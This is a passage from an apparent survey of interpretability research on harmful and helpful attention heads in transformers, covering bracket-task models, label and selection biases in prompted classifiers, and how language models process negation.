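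These heads therefore predict the rule without measurably affecting it. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues say explicitly that the reversal in the bracket task, where ablating a predictive head strengthens the rule, shows that this can happen, not that it generally does. The English heads are also a more ambiguous sign, because the main auxiliary is always the first one in-distribution, so a head that simply attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify. This may be why the heads identified most of the models that followed the correct rule, but with only moderate precision. The English is also simple, with a vocabulary of 71 tokens.

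The importance of attention patterns varies even among bracket tasks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 or more types of bracket. A simple probe could read the current depth from the models' activations, but removing the directions it used had almost no effect. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. An average over the string can be enough when there is only one bracket type, as in the counting and nesting task, but it does not show which of many types to close. Sharma and colleagues found the same contrast in templated English sentences where a verb must agree with a distant subject. Blocking the link from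 subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

Some evidence suggests that networks reuse what they learn from brackets when they process ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on strings with many types of bracket. They used the pruning method from the heuristic core study to find the half of its heads that mattered most, then trained the whole model on English web text. Keeping only those heads and mean-ablating the rest preserved English performance significantly better than keeping a random half. The heads mattered more for syntax and meaning than for the forms of words.

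The link to nesting is less clear. Their strings allowed brackets of different types to cross, as in `([)]`, so the model did not need to check that everything nested properly. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The benefits persisted, but they came only from training tasks that improved retrieval of earlier text, and they were not consistently accompanied by better judgements of grammar. Bracket strings may therefore be a good model of how a network finds an earlier token, but a poorer one of how it handles sentence structure.

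Natural text classification also rarely involves a choice between two complete rules. Word overlap, negation and sentence structure can all affect the same prediction, and a model may use each to some extent. Researchers usually cannot train 270 copies of a large model to see which heads go with which behaviour. When they have several copies, they may need to match heads by what they do instead of by position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared training runs of a 14-million-parameter language model on ambiguous words and found that performance developed similarly across runs, but the layer containing the key heads varied markedly.

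## Helpful and harmful components in prompted classifiers

The bracket classifiers learned their rules from thousands of labelled strings in training, whereas a prompted classifier gets only the few labelled examples in its prompt for its task. Three methods are designed to find the components that help or harm a prompted classifier. They use different definitions of harm, so the same head can count as harmful under one method but not another.

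### Shortcuts that come from the prompt

To classify a film review by prompting a language model, the user writes a few reviews with their labels in a fixed format, such as "Review: a joy from start to finish. Sentiment: positive". The new review goes last, and the text stops after "Sentiment:". The classifier's answer is whichever label the model scores higher as the next token. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and the labelled examples *demonstrations*.

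*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the resulting errors into three kinds, following earlier work. *Majority bias* is toward the label that occurs most often in the prompt, *recency bias* is toward the labels of the last demonstrations, and *common token bias* is toward label words that were frequent in the model's general training text. Multiple-choice questions add *selection bias*, a tendency to choose a particular letter or position, such as option A.

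The wording and layout of the prompt also affect accuracy. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, asked Llama-2-7B to sort news items into four topics. Replacing one line break in the prompt with a space raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 88.5%.

Not all of these are shortcuts in the strict sense. Recency bias is one, because it relies on the last demonstration's label, a cue with no bearing on the new review. A constant preference for "positive" responds to no cue and pushes every answer the same way. In the word-overlap experiments, researchers had to rule out a push towards one label as a rival explanation, but in prompted classifiers they often want to remove it.

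The prompt can have an extreme effect, even in recent models. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations each and asked whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. With balanced demonstrations, Qwen3-8B got 86% of the dog descriptions right. It got 42% right when seven of the eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were. When the demonstrations instead had a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This suggests that the neglect of "dog" isn't just a sensible inference from a prompt in which the answer is always "cat".

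### A prediction from each component

Chang and colleagues started from the fact that a transformer's label scores are a sum of direct contributions. The final rescaling step complicates this, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole sum. They took that number from the full run and applied it to each component separately. If z(j) is the output of component j at the last position, r is the rescaling and U is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores, then

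g(j) = U · (r × z(j)), and the model's scores = g(1) + g(2) + … + g(N)

The split is exact. Each g(j) contains a score for every label, so one can treat the component as a small classifier that predicts the label with the highest score. That prediction is the component's *direct vote*. Comparing these votes with the correct labels gives an accuracy for each head and MLP layer.

Chang and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual components in four models on eight tasks, with 15 prompts per task and 2,000 test examples balanced between labels. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Llama-2-7B averaged 75.8% with four demonstrations, while its best single component got 91.7% and its worst got 12.1%. Between 23% and 30% of the components in each model were *label-biased*, meaning they predicted the same label for every test example. The most biased ones did so even when all the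 demonstrations had the other label, so their bias probably comes from the model's weights rather than the prompt.

The best component's accuracy is inflated because Chang and colleagues used the test labels to pick it from about a thousand. When they ran the same search on a Llama-2-7B with random weights, the best component reached only 55.2% on SST-2. Lucky selection therefore explains at most a few points of the 91.7%.

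A component with 12% accuracy on a two-label task carries information about the answer, since reversing its choices would give 88%. Chang and colleagues examined the five worst heads on SST-2. Three attended mainly to the label words in the demonstrations, and usually more to the correct label than to the wrong one. The more they attended to "positive", the more they lowered that label's score. On other tasks, the worst heads mostly attended to punctuation or to the marker that opens the text, and their function there is unclear.

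Whether a component is harmful can depend on the question. Chang and colleagues had Mistral-Instruct-7B choose the more plausible middle sentence for a short story in one task and the less plausible one in another. The model scored 76.8% on the first task but only 40.6% on the second, apparently because it misread the negative instruction. The component that was worst on the first task scored 58.7% on the second by itself, 18 points higher than the whole model.

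Their method for improving a classifier gives each component a weight w(j), so that

new scores = w(1)·g(1) + w(2)·g(2) + … + w(N)·g(N)

All weights start at 1. With 24 labelled examples, three or four go into the prompt and the rest train the weights, by minimising

Σ −log P(right label) + λ Σ |w(j)|

The second term pulls the weights towards zero. The weights apply only to the direct contributions, after the network has finished running, so no later layer reacts to the change and self-repair cannot interfere. This also means the method cannot change what one component passes to another.

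The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks. The calibration baseline uses the same examples to learn one weight per label instead of one per component.

| Model | 3–4 demonstrations | 24 demonstrations | Calibration | Component weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2% | 63.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 73.5% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
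| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

Component weights gain 1.6 to 6.0 points over putting all 24 examples in the prompt, but only 0.5 to 2.1 points over calibration. In three of the four models, calibration therefore achieves about two thirds of the gain or more by correcting the balance between labels, without any knowledge of the components. Part of the remaining gain may also come from correcting this balance, since changing the weight of a label-biased component shifts it. The topic task is an exception, with Llama-2-7B reaching 88.1% with component weights and 78.4% with calibration, so knowing which components to rely on can matter a good deal.

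### Components with a fixed preference

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for components that favour one label regardless of the text, and switched them off. They also read direct votes, but they divided MLP layers more finely. An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text, and they treated each vector as a component.

For a head, let a(j, k) be its direct score for label j on text k. UniBias flags the head if it meets three conditions over a sample of texts:

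1. The label scores are high in total, so the head has something to do with the labels: the average of Σ a(j, k) over texts exceeds a threshold.
2. The scores are uneven, so the head favours some labels: their average distance from the mean label score exceeds a second threshold.
3. The scores hardly change from text to text: their standard deviation divided by their mean is below a third threshold.

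(The printed formula for the second condition adds up signed distances from the mean, which always cancel to zero. The method presumably uses their size.)

The third condition matters most because it distinguishes a head that always favors one label from a head that does the task. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of good and bad reviews, and one head gives "positive" 3 points and "negative" 1 point on every review. A second head gives the same scores on good reviews but swaps them on bad ones. On each review, the two heads' scores have the same total and are equally uneven. But the first head's scores never vary across reviews, while each of the second head's label scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore 0 for the first head and 0.5 for the second, so suitable thresholds flag only the first.

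UniBias sets its thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that makes the model's average label scores most balanced on 20 labelled examples per class. It then sets the flagged components to zero. Zero ablation works better here than mean ablation, which would restore a fixed preference for a label.

One of the heads that UniBias flagged fits recency bias. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one positive and one negative demonstration, head 16.29 attended far more to whichever came last. Head 16.19, which UniBias did not flag, tended to attend to the demonstration whose label matched the new review. Its attention alone would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly.

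Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on 12 datasets with one demonstration per class. In Llama-2-7B, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5%, compared with 68.7% for the best of three calibration methods. In Llama-2-13B, it rose from 72.5% to 75.5%, compared with 73.1% for the best calibration method. Nearly half of the 13B model's gain comes from one dataset, COPA, which has only 100 test questions. UniBias also outperformed the baselines on two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. In Llama-2-7B, changing the demonstrations, their order or the prompt format shifted accuracy by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 points with it.

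Many of the same heads were flagged repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues masked a fixed list of eight, including 16.29, on six tasks, and average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.0%. Selecting components separately for each task raised it to 74.8%. However, the eight heads were often flagged together, and Zhou and colleagues did not report the effect of masking each one alone. Two heads with opposite fixed preferences could cancel each other out, and masking either one would then create a bias that the full model did not have.

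A more recent test gives a mixed picture. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, ran UniBias as a baseline for their own method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They presented the options of every question in every possible order. This is a proper shifted test for a preference for one letter or position, because the right answer is equally often in each place. Besides accuracy, they measured *consistency*, which for questions with two options is the share on which the model chooses the same answer in both orders. Four of their seven tests ask a model to judge which of two responses is better. The table shows the scores before and after masking:

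| Test | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B consistency | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 59.6 → 68.5 | 25.2 → 59.4 | 71.2 → 67.0 | 56.3 → 52.7 |
| JudgeBench | 35.0 → 50.2 | 34.8 → 23.0 | 43.9 → 52.2 | 45.5 → 26.1 |
| PreferenceBench | 60.8 → 79.7 | 22.6 → 65.6 | 82.3 → 75.8 | 70.2 → 55.4 |
| RewardBench | 60.5 → 68.4 | 31.5 → 64.4 | 79.3 → 66.6 | 73.8 → 45.9 |

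Masking made Llama more accurate and more consistent on three of these four tests. It made Qwen3-8B less consistent on all four and less accurate on three. JudgeBench was the exception for both models, but masking was not much of a success there for either. A model that always picks the first response scores exactly 50% over both orders and has a consistency of zero. A rise in accuracy to about 50% with a fall in consistency is therefore what we would expect if the model had come to rely more on position.

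On the three multiple-choice tests, Llama gained 5 to 7 points, while Qwen3-8B gained on two and lost slightly on the third. Qwen3-32B was more consistent than Qwen3-8B from the start, and masking left its accuracy the same or higher on six of the seven tests, so UniBias does not seem to harm models just because they have little bias to begin with. It is hard to predict from these results which models the method will suit.

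### One gate per head

The third method doesn't look at direct votes. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied the output of every attention head by a gate G between 0 and 1, and fitted all the gates together with the model's weights frozen. This resembles the pruning masks in the heuristic core study, except that the gates scale heads towards zero instead of their average, and the target is the right answer instead of the full model's prediction. They minimised

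−Σ log P(right answer | text, G) − λ Σ s(G)

where s(G) is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that it cannot dominate. It rises as a gate opens. With a positive λ the second term nudges gates towards 1, and with a negative λ it nudges them towards 0.

The two directions solve a problem with fitting gates only once. If a head's gate ends up at 1, the head may be necessary, or it may make no difference and have stayed where it was. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted the gates without the second term, then continued from there twice, once in each direction. Call the results G⁺ and G⁻. A head that matters stays put under both nudges, while a head that doesn't matter follows them:

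| Role | G⁺ (nudged towards 1) | G⁻ (nudged towards 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems, questions about syntax, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. To check the roles, they started from the G⁺ gates and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. The probability of the right answer fell without the facilitating heads, barely changed without the irrelevant ones, and rose without the interfering ones. They did not report an accuracy gain over calibration or any other baseline, since they meant the method for analysis. The check compares heads within the same fitted set of gates that produced the scores, so it doesn't show what switching off an interfering head would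 do to the unmodified model.

The roles change a great deal from one fit to the next. Nam and colleagues repeated every fit with ten random seeds. On CommonsenseQA, the percentage of heads in each role was:

| Model | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every fit | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.9 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.5 | 75.4 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
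| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |

In the 3B model, more than half of the heads interfered in at least one of the ten fits, but none interfered in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Deleting the heads that interfered in a single fit would mostly remove heads that another fit would have kept.

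Activation patching, a separate method, gives some support to the facilitation scores. On tasks such as giving a word's antonym, the heads it had singled out scored higher for facilitation than the rest. However, Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over ten or twenty fits, which suits a method that finds a different sufficient group of heads each time.

Nam and colleagues also fitted gates to preserve performance on one set of prompts and destroy it on another. One set explained the task in an instruction, and the other showed it through ten demonstrations. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates fitted on five other tasks to preserve performance with demonstrations lowered that accuracy only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to zero. When the gates were meant to preserve performance with instructions instead, accuracy with demonstrations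 fell to zero, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The heads that infer a task from demonstrations are thus partly separable from the rest. This is encouraging for removing recency or majority bias, which can only enter through the demonstrations, but Nam and colleagues did not try to remove either.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, reused the gates to reduce overconfident errors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They call a head "interfering" if its gate closes under the nudge towards 0 and opens under the nudge towards 1, whereas Nam and colleagues call such heads irrelevant. When Ren and colleagues masked the heads that met this definition on confidently correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from about 60% to 43%. They typically fitted the gates on fewer than 50 questions, which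 may explain why heads that seemed dispensable in the fit mattered on the test. Their final method masks only six to eight heads and keeps accuracy at about 61%.

### Three verdicts on the same head

A direct vote, a single ablation and a fitted gate measure different things. The vote counts only what a component adds to the final sum. Ablating only that component, with all others left on, also measures every resulting change in later layers. A fitted gate shows whether the component is useful in the best combination the fitting found.

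An invented example shows how far they can differ. Suppose that in every prompt of a test set, the last demonstration's label is wrong for the new review. Head H adds 1 point to the right label's score. While H is on, two later heads, B and R, contribute nothing. If H is off, B adds 3 points to that score, and R copies the last demonstration's label, which subtracts 2 points. All other components together add 0.5.

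| Switched off | H | B | R | Others | Lead of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| H | off | +3 | −2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| R | +1 | 0 | off | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| H and R | off | +3 | off | +0.5 | +3.5 |

The three methods give different results for H, and all three are correct. H is a perfect component when judged by its direct vote, which favours the right label every time. It does nothing under single ablation, because the lead is 1.5 points with or without it. It interferes according to the fitted gates, because the best combination has H and R off and B on. If the fitting procedure never tests closing the gates for H and R together, it would keep H, which is one way a head's role could change between runs.

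Whether a component counts as helpful or harmful also depends on the prompts. If the last demonstration had the correct label, R would add 2 points instead of subtracting 2. Switching off H alone would then raise the lead from 1.5 to 5.5, so H would also count as harmful under single ablation.

Liu found that different tests of a head's role disagreed in Pythia-1B, a small language model. When all the demonstrations had the label "cat", two heads in layers 10 and 11 made the largest direct contributions to the score for "cat". Setting them to zero did not reduce the bias, and it lowered accuracy with balanced demonstrations, so the heads seem to promote labels in general. But the layer 10 head does contribute to the bias, because replacing its output with its output from a balanced prompt restored 17% of the lost probability of "dog". Doing the same for four heads restored 88%. Unlike zeroing,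 this replacement adds information in favour of "dog".

Chang and colleagues compared direct votes with ablation for groups of components. They removed the 50 best or the 50 worst voters from Llama-2-7B, about 5% of the total:

| Removed | SST-2 | RTE | MultiNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8% | 68.9% | 34.4% | 70.0% |
| 50 best voters | 53.4% | 57.8% | 34.3% | 26.8% |
| 50 worst voters | 72.3% | 65.4% | 35.7% | 72.6% |

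RTE is another entailment dataset, and AG News is the topic task. Removing the components with the most accurate votes sharply reduced accuracy except on MultiNLI, where the model was already close to guessing. Removing the 50 with the least accurate votes raised accuracy slightly on two tasks and lowered it on the other two. Chang and colleagues read this as broad agreement between the two measures. That is fair for the good components, but inaccurate votes did not reliably identify harmful ones. If those 50 components had only been adding wrong answers to the sum, removing them should have raised accuracy on every task.

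Ablating heads one at a time can also miss important components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes early layers that matter as a group, but their contribution is the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths each, so no test of individual heads would pick any of them out. But single ablation can reveal components whose direct votes may be uninformative. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports a large drop in accuracy from removing one head in layer 6. At the final position, this head appears to collect what the model computed at the end of each demonstration, which later layers can then use.

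### Harmful on which data?

The methods need different amounts of labelled data. Component weights need 12 or 24 labelled examples, including those in the prompt. UniBias uses labels only to balance the classes in its sample. Zhou and colleagues found that about 40 unlabelled examples per class worked as well if the dataset is balanced. The balance matters because UniBias is designed to produce balanced predictions. If nine in ten reviews are positive, removing a mild preference for "positive" could lower accuracy.

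In a classification task, the gating method of Nam and colleagues requires the correct label for every text, because the label is the next token to be predicted. They nevertheless present the method as needing no labelled data, since it only predicts the next token.

None of the three methods chooses components by their effect on shifted data. Component weights and gates both favour components that raise the probability of the right answer on examples from the task. If most reviews that mention Clara Voss are positive, the head that carries her name raises that probability, so it would get a large weight and count as facilitating. UniBias would also leave the head in place, because its output changes with the text. In the two-by-two table of helpful and harmful components, these methods look for components in the bottom row, where ablation improves in-distribution accuracy, but a component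 that carries a shortcut is in the top row.

Unlike misleading cues in the text, shortcuts that come from the prompt lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. The label of the last demonstration, for example, is unrelated to the right answer for a new review, so a head that copies it reduces accuracy. For recency and selection bias, a balanced test set can therefore serve the same purpose as a shifted one. This makes the three methods better suited to biases in the prompt than to misleading cues in the text.

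Chang and colleagues did test individual components on shifted data after choosing them on ordinary data. They took the best component from one dataset and used it alone on a related one:

| Model | Yelp reviews: full model / one component | Medical inference: full model / one component | BoolQ contrast set: full model / one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.7 / 94.9 | 34.3 / 42.6 | 64.9 / 64.3 |
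| Llama-2-13B | 95.9 / 96.0 | 46.8 / 55.9 | 72.0 / 72.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 97.0 / 95.6 | 57.3 / 61.9 | 74.6 / 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.8 / 95.9 | 61.0 / 61.3 | 77.3 / 73.9 |

The texts in the first two columns differ from the task's ordinary data in subject matter or source, but any given shortcut may still work on them. A contrast set is more likely to break a shortcut because it consists of existing examples with small edits, which typically change the right answer. On contrast sets, the single component was about as good as the full model in three cases and 3.4 points worse in the fourth. Components that do well on a task's ordinary data thus transfer to new material, but little evidence suggests that they resist misleading cues better than the full model.

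By contrast, in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) chose a single head of an image classifier by its accuracy on labelled shifted data. This raised accuracy on shifted bird photographs from 83.4% to 85.7% and left in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged.

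## Ignored negation in large language models

Large language models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The word goes with "fly", and it would be a good answer if the sentence said "can". Word association is a shortcut here: it gives the right answer on ordinary sentences and the wrong one once someone adds "not". (Classifiers that treat any negation word as a sign of contradiction make a different mistake, because they give the word too much influence.)

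Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed UniBias) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that attention in the later layers of six models promotes the answer that would fit the sentence without its negation. Cutting off that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points.

### A choice between two answers

A language model can continue a sentence with any token, but Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of only two. Each entry in their dataset has a pair of prompts and a pair of answers:

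| Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" | frog | dog |
| "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | dog | frog |

Zhou and colleagues wrote half of their 162 questions by hand, had GPT-4 produce the rest, and put each question into four wordings, for 648 entries. The un-negated prompts are the in-distribution test set and the negated ones are the shifted set. As in other prompted classifiers, the model's answer is the higher-scoring of two label words, but here the labels change from question to question. Since "frog" is right for one prompt and wrong for its negated version, a model cannot do well on both by always favouring the same word.

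The six models had about 7 billion parameters each, and all were *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. They got 92% to 97% of the un-negated prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. The lower scores look like guessing, but they would be below 10% if "not" had no effect, because a model would then choose "frog" both times.

To measure the effect of "not" directly, let L be the lead of the answer that fits the negated prompt:

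L = score of "dog" − score of "frog"

A model is *sensitive* on an entry if L is higher for the negated prompt than for the un-negated one. For example, if L is −7 without "not" and −1 with it, the model is sensitive because "not" moved L by 6 points in the right direction, but it still answers "frog". The six models were sensitive on 95% to 98% of entries.

Zhou and colleagues checked that this wasn't chance by replacing the two answers with random tokens, 500 times per model. The random tokens never produced as large an average shift as the real answers. They also repeated the test with several right and wrong answers per prompt, and accuracy on negated prompts was still only 53% to 64%. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, since any shift in the right direction counts. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could raise the score of "frog" in the un-negated prompt. The ablations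 give stronger evidence that the models process negation.

### Cutting off late attention

In transformers, attention heads that are not needed for a given text tend to attend to its first token, which carries little information. Zhou and colleagues used this tendency in their ablation method, *Attention Sink*. In chosen layers, they restricted every head at the final position to attending only to the first token and the final position itself. The heads could then no longer bring in information from words such as "amphibian", while the MLP layers kept working. This is less drastic than zero ablation because the final position already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to those two tokens in normal use.

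They cut off attention in this way from a chosen layer to the end of the network, and tried every starting layer. The table shows the best result for each model:

| Model | Un-negated accuracy, full model | Negated accuracy, full model | Negated accuracy, late attention cut | Cut starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
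| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

General damage to the models cannot explain these gains, because most of them started near 50% accuracy and ended well above it. Accuracy on un-negated prompts also stayed close to its normal level when attention was cut from the best layer onwards. The late attention therefore helps slightly on un-negated prompts and hurts on negated ones, which puts it in the top right cell of the two-by-two table of helpful and harmful components.

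The reported gains are probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts on which they report results. This matters most for the two Qwen models, where a gain of about 8 points is only about 13 of the 162 questions. This choice is unlikely to account for the gains of 15 to 21 points in the other four models. After the cut, about a third of the answers to negated prompts were still wrong.

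They also tried skipping the later layers by reading the answer from the running sum partway through the network. In every model, this helped less than cutting only attention. In Llama-3.1, the best result was 53.6%, compared with 67.8% for cutting only attention. The later MLP layers therefore seem to help with negated prompts, and the harm comes from the attention between them.

To narrow down the location, Zhou and colleagues cut attention in a small window of layers at a time. In Llama-3.1, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the window was around layer 14 and rose when it was around layer 17. Windows much later in the network had little effect. Mistral showed a similar pattern. This sweep serves as a control because it shows that the improvement depends on which layers are cut. Zhou and colleagues write of "shortcut attention heads", but they cut all the heads in a layer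 together, so the experiment locates the shortcut in a range of layers and not in particular heads.

### When the bias appears

In base models, the bias must come from pre-training. Zhou and colleagues looked for when it appears by testing copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then recovered and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the early fall suggests that OLMo-2 learned which words go together before it learned to override the association. The copies were sensitive to "not" from early in training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the harmful attention formed during the early fall, but they did not confirm this by ablating the early copies.

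### How "not" reaches the answer

A network could process "not an amphibian" in two ways. It could raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call *suppression*. Or it could build a representation of the whole phrase that directly raises the scores of mammals and birds, which they call *construction*. They found signs of both in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, and propose this sequence:

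1. Attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations there whether the prompt was negated.
2. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama-3.1, carries a representation of "not an amphibian" to the final position.
3. Later MLP layers use this representation to raise the scores of suitable answers.

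The ablation around layer 14 is good evidence for the second step. Path patching also supports it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the output of these attention layers with the layers' output on the un-negated prompt, many answers flipped.

The evidence that construction matters more than suppression is weaker. For each attention layer from 10 to 18, Zhou and colleagues listed the ten tokens whose scores the layer's output raised most, and had another language model judge whether any of them fitted the negated phrase. At least one did for more than 80% of prompts, such as "solid" for "not gas". The same search among the tokens whose scores fell most found words related to the original phrase for more than 30% of prompts. But "solid" is also associated with "gas", so attention might raise its score even without "not" in the prompt. Running the same search on the un-negated prompts would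 have tested this, but Zhou and colleagues report it only for the negated ones.

In the third step, they looked at sparse autoencoder features in the later MLP layers of Llama-3.1. One feature raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe" after a prompt about operating systems that are not open source. They checked about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features of this kind for eight.

All of this concerns explicit negation words such as "not", "no" and "cannot", and may not extend to prefixes such as "un-". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix instead of with "not".

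### Shortcuts that compete and shortcuts that feed

Whether ablating a shortcut helps depends on how it interacts with the mechanism that gets the answer right. In the example above, L was −7 without "not" and −1 with it, so the negation mechanism contributes +6. Suppose that late attention contributes −3 to L on both prompts by promoting "frog". If that is its only effect, it *competes* with the negation mechanism, and removing it changes L to −4 and +2, which makes both answers right.

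Now suppose that the negation mechanism depends on the shortcut, because it needs the same attention to identify which animals are amphibians before it can lower their scores. Removing the shortcut then removes both the −3 and the +6, which leaves L at −4 for both prompts, and the model answers "frog" whether or not the sentence contains "not". BERT's early word-matching heads are an example, since removing them made the classifier follow the overlap heuristic more often.

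A competing shortcut is therefore the better target for ablation. Removing it uncovers an ability the model already has, whereas removing a component that feeds the right mechanism leaves the model with less information to use. The order of the layers suggests which kind a shortcut is. In Llama-3.1, information about the negated phrase reaches the final position around layer 14, and cutting attention from layer 17 onwards cannot remove what is already in the running sum there. This order is not conclusive, because a later step could still need both that information and the output of the late attention. But cutting the late attention raises accuracy on negated prompts with little loss on ordinary ones, which shows that it mostly competes with the right mechanism.

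In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) instead ablated heads that they believed negation depends on. They used activation patching to find a few heads in GPT-2 small, mostly in layers 4 to 6, whose outputs change how the model responds to negation. They measured the log-probability of a target word after an affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one, and took a higher value to mean weaker sensitivity to negation. Zeroing the heads raised this value on their template sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a separate set of natural sentences. Zeroing random heads had almost no effect.

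These heads clearly affect the measure, but it is hard to tell whether they help. If the target word fits the affirmative sentence, as "France" fits "Paris is the capital of", a model that handles negation well should give it a lower probability after "not". That raises the value, which Al Mofael and colleagues would count as a failure.

### When the correction is too weak

When a model answers a negated prompt wrongly, the push towards the original answer is stronger than the correction for "not". Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to an overly strong push, while Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, argue that the correction is often too weak.

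They built a much larger benchmark of 105,048 prompt pairs, with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and let the models answer freely. When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The problem is not confined to small or old models, as GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

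Yoon and colleagues found that the heads that retrieve "Madrid" become less active under negation, while certain MLP neurons promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris". Research suggests that human readers instead retrieve the original meaning first and then use it to work out what to exclude. If language models did the same, the retrieval heads would feed the negation mechanism. In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" to the prompt reduced the share of one retrieval head's attention on words that point to the answer, such as "Spain", from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer. This correction was smaller when the model repeated its original answer, with the share falling from 38% to 17%.

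Yoon and colleagues then intervened on prompts where the model had repeated its answer. They either removed what five retrieval heads copied from the answer-bearing words, or doubled the change that negation causes in 256 MLP neurons. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer:

| Model | Heads' contribution removed | Neurons' change doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
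| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |

Removing the heads' contribution rarely helped, while strengthening the neurons' response changed a quarter to two fifths of the answers. Doing both outperformed the same intervention on random components by 30 to 44 points. The retrieval heads did not support the original answer more in the failures than in the successes, whereas one would expect more support if an unusually strong competing answer caused the failures.

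This does not refute the account of Zhou and colleagues. Removing part of the output of five heads is a much smaller intervention than cutting off all attention in the last third or half of a network. The tasks also differ, since "frog" is generally associated with "amphibian", while "Madrid" is a particular fact that the model has to retrieve. Yoon and colleagues do show that removing the contribution of heads that support the wrong answer can still leave most of the errors in place.

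If the correction is too weak, training can strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues extended the change that negation already causes in a model's scores:

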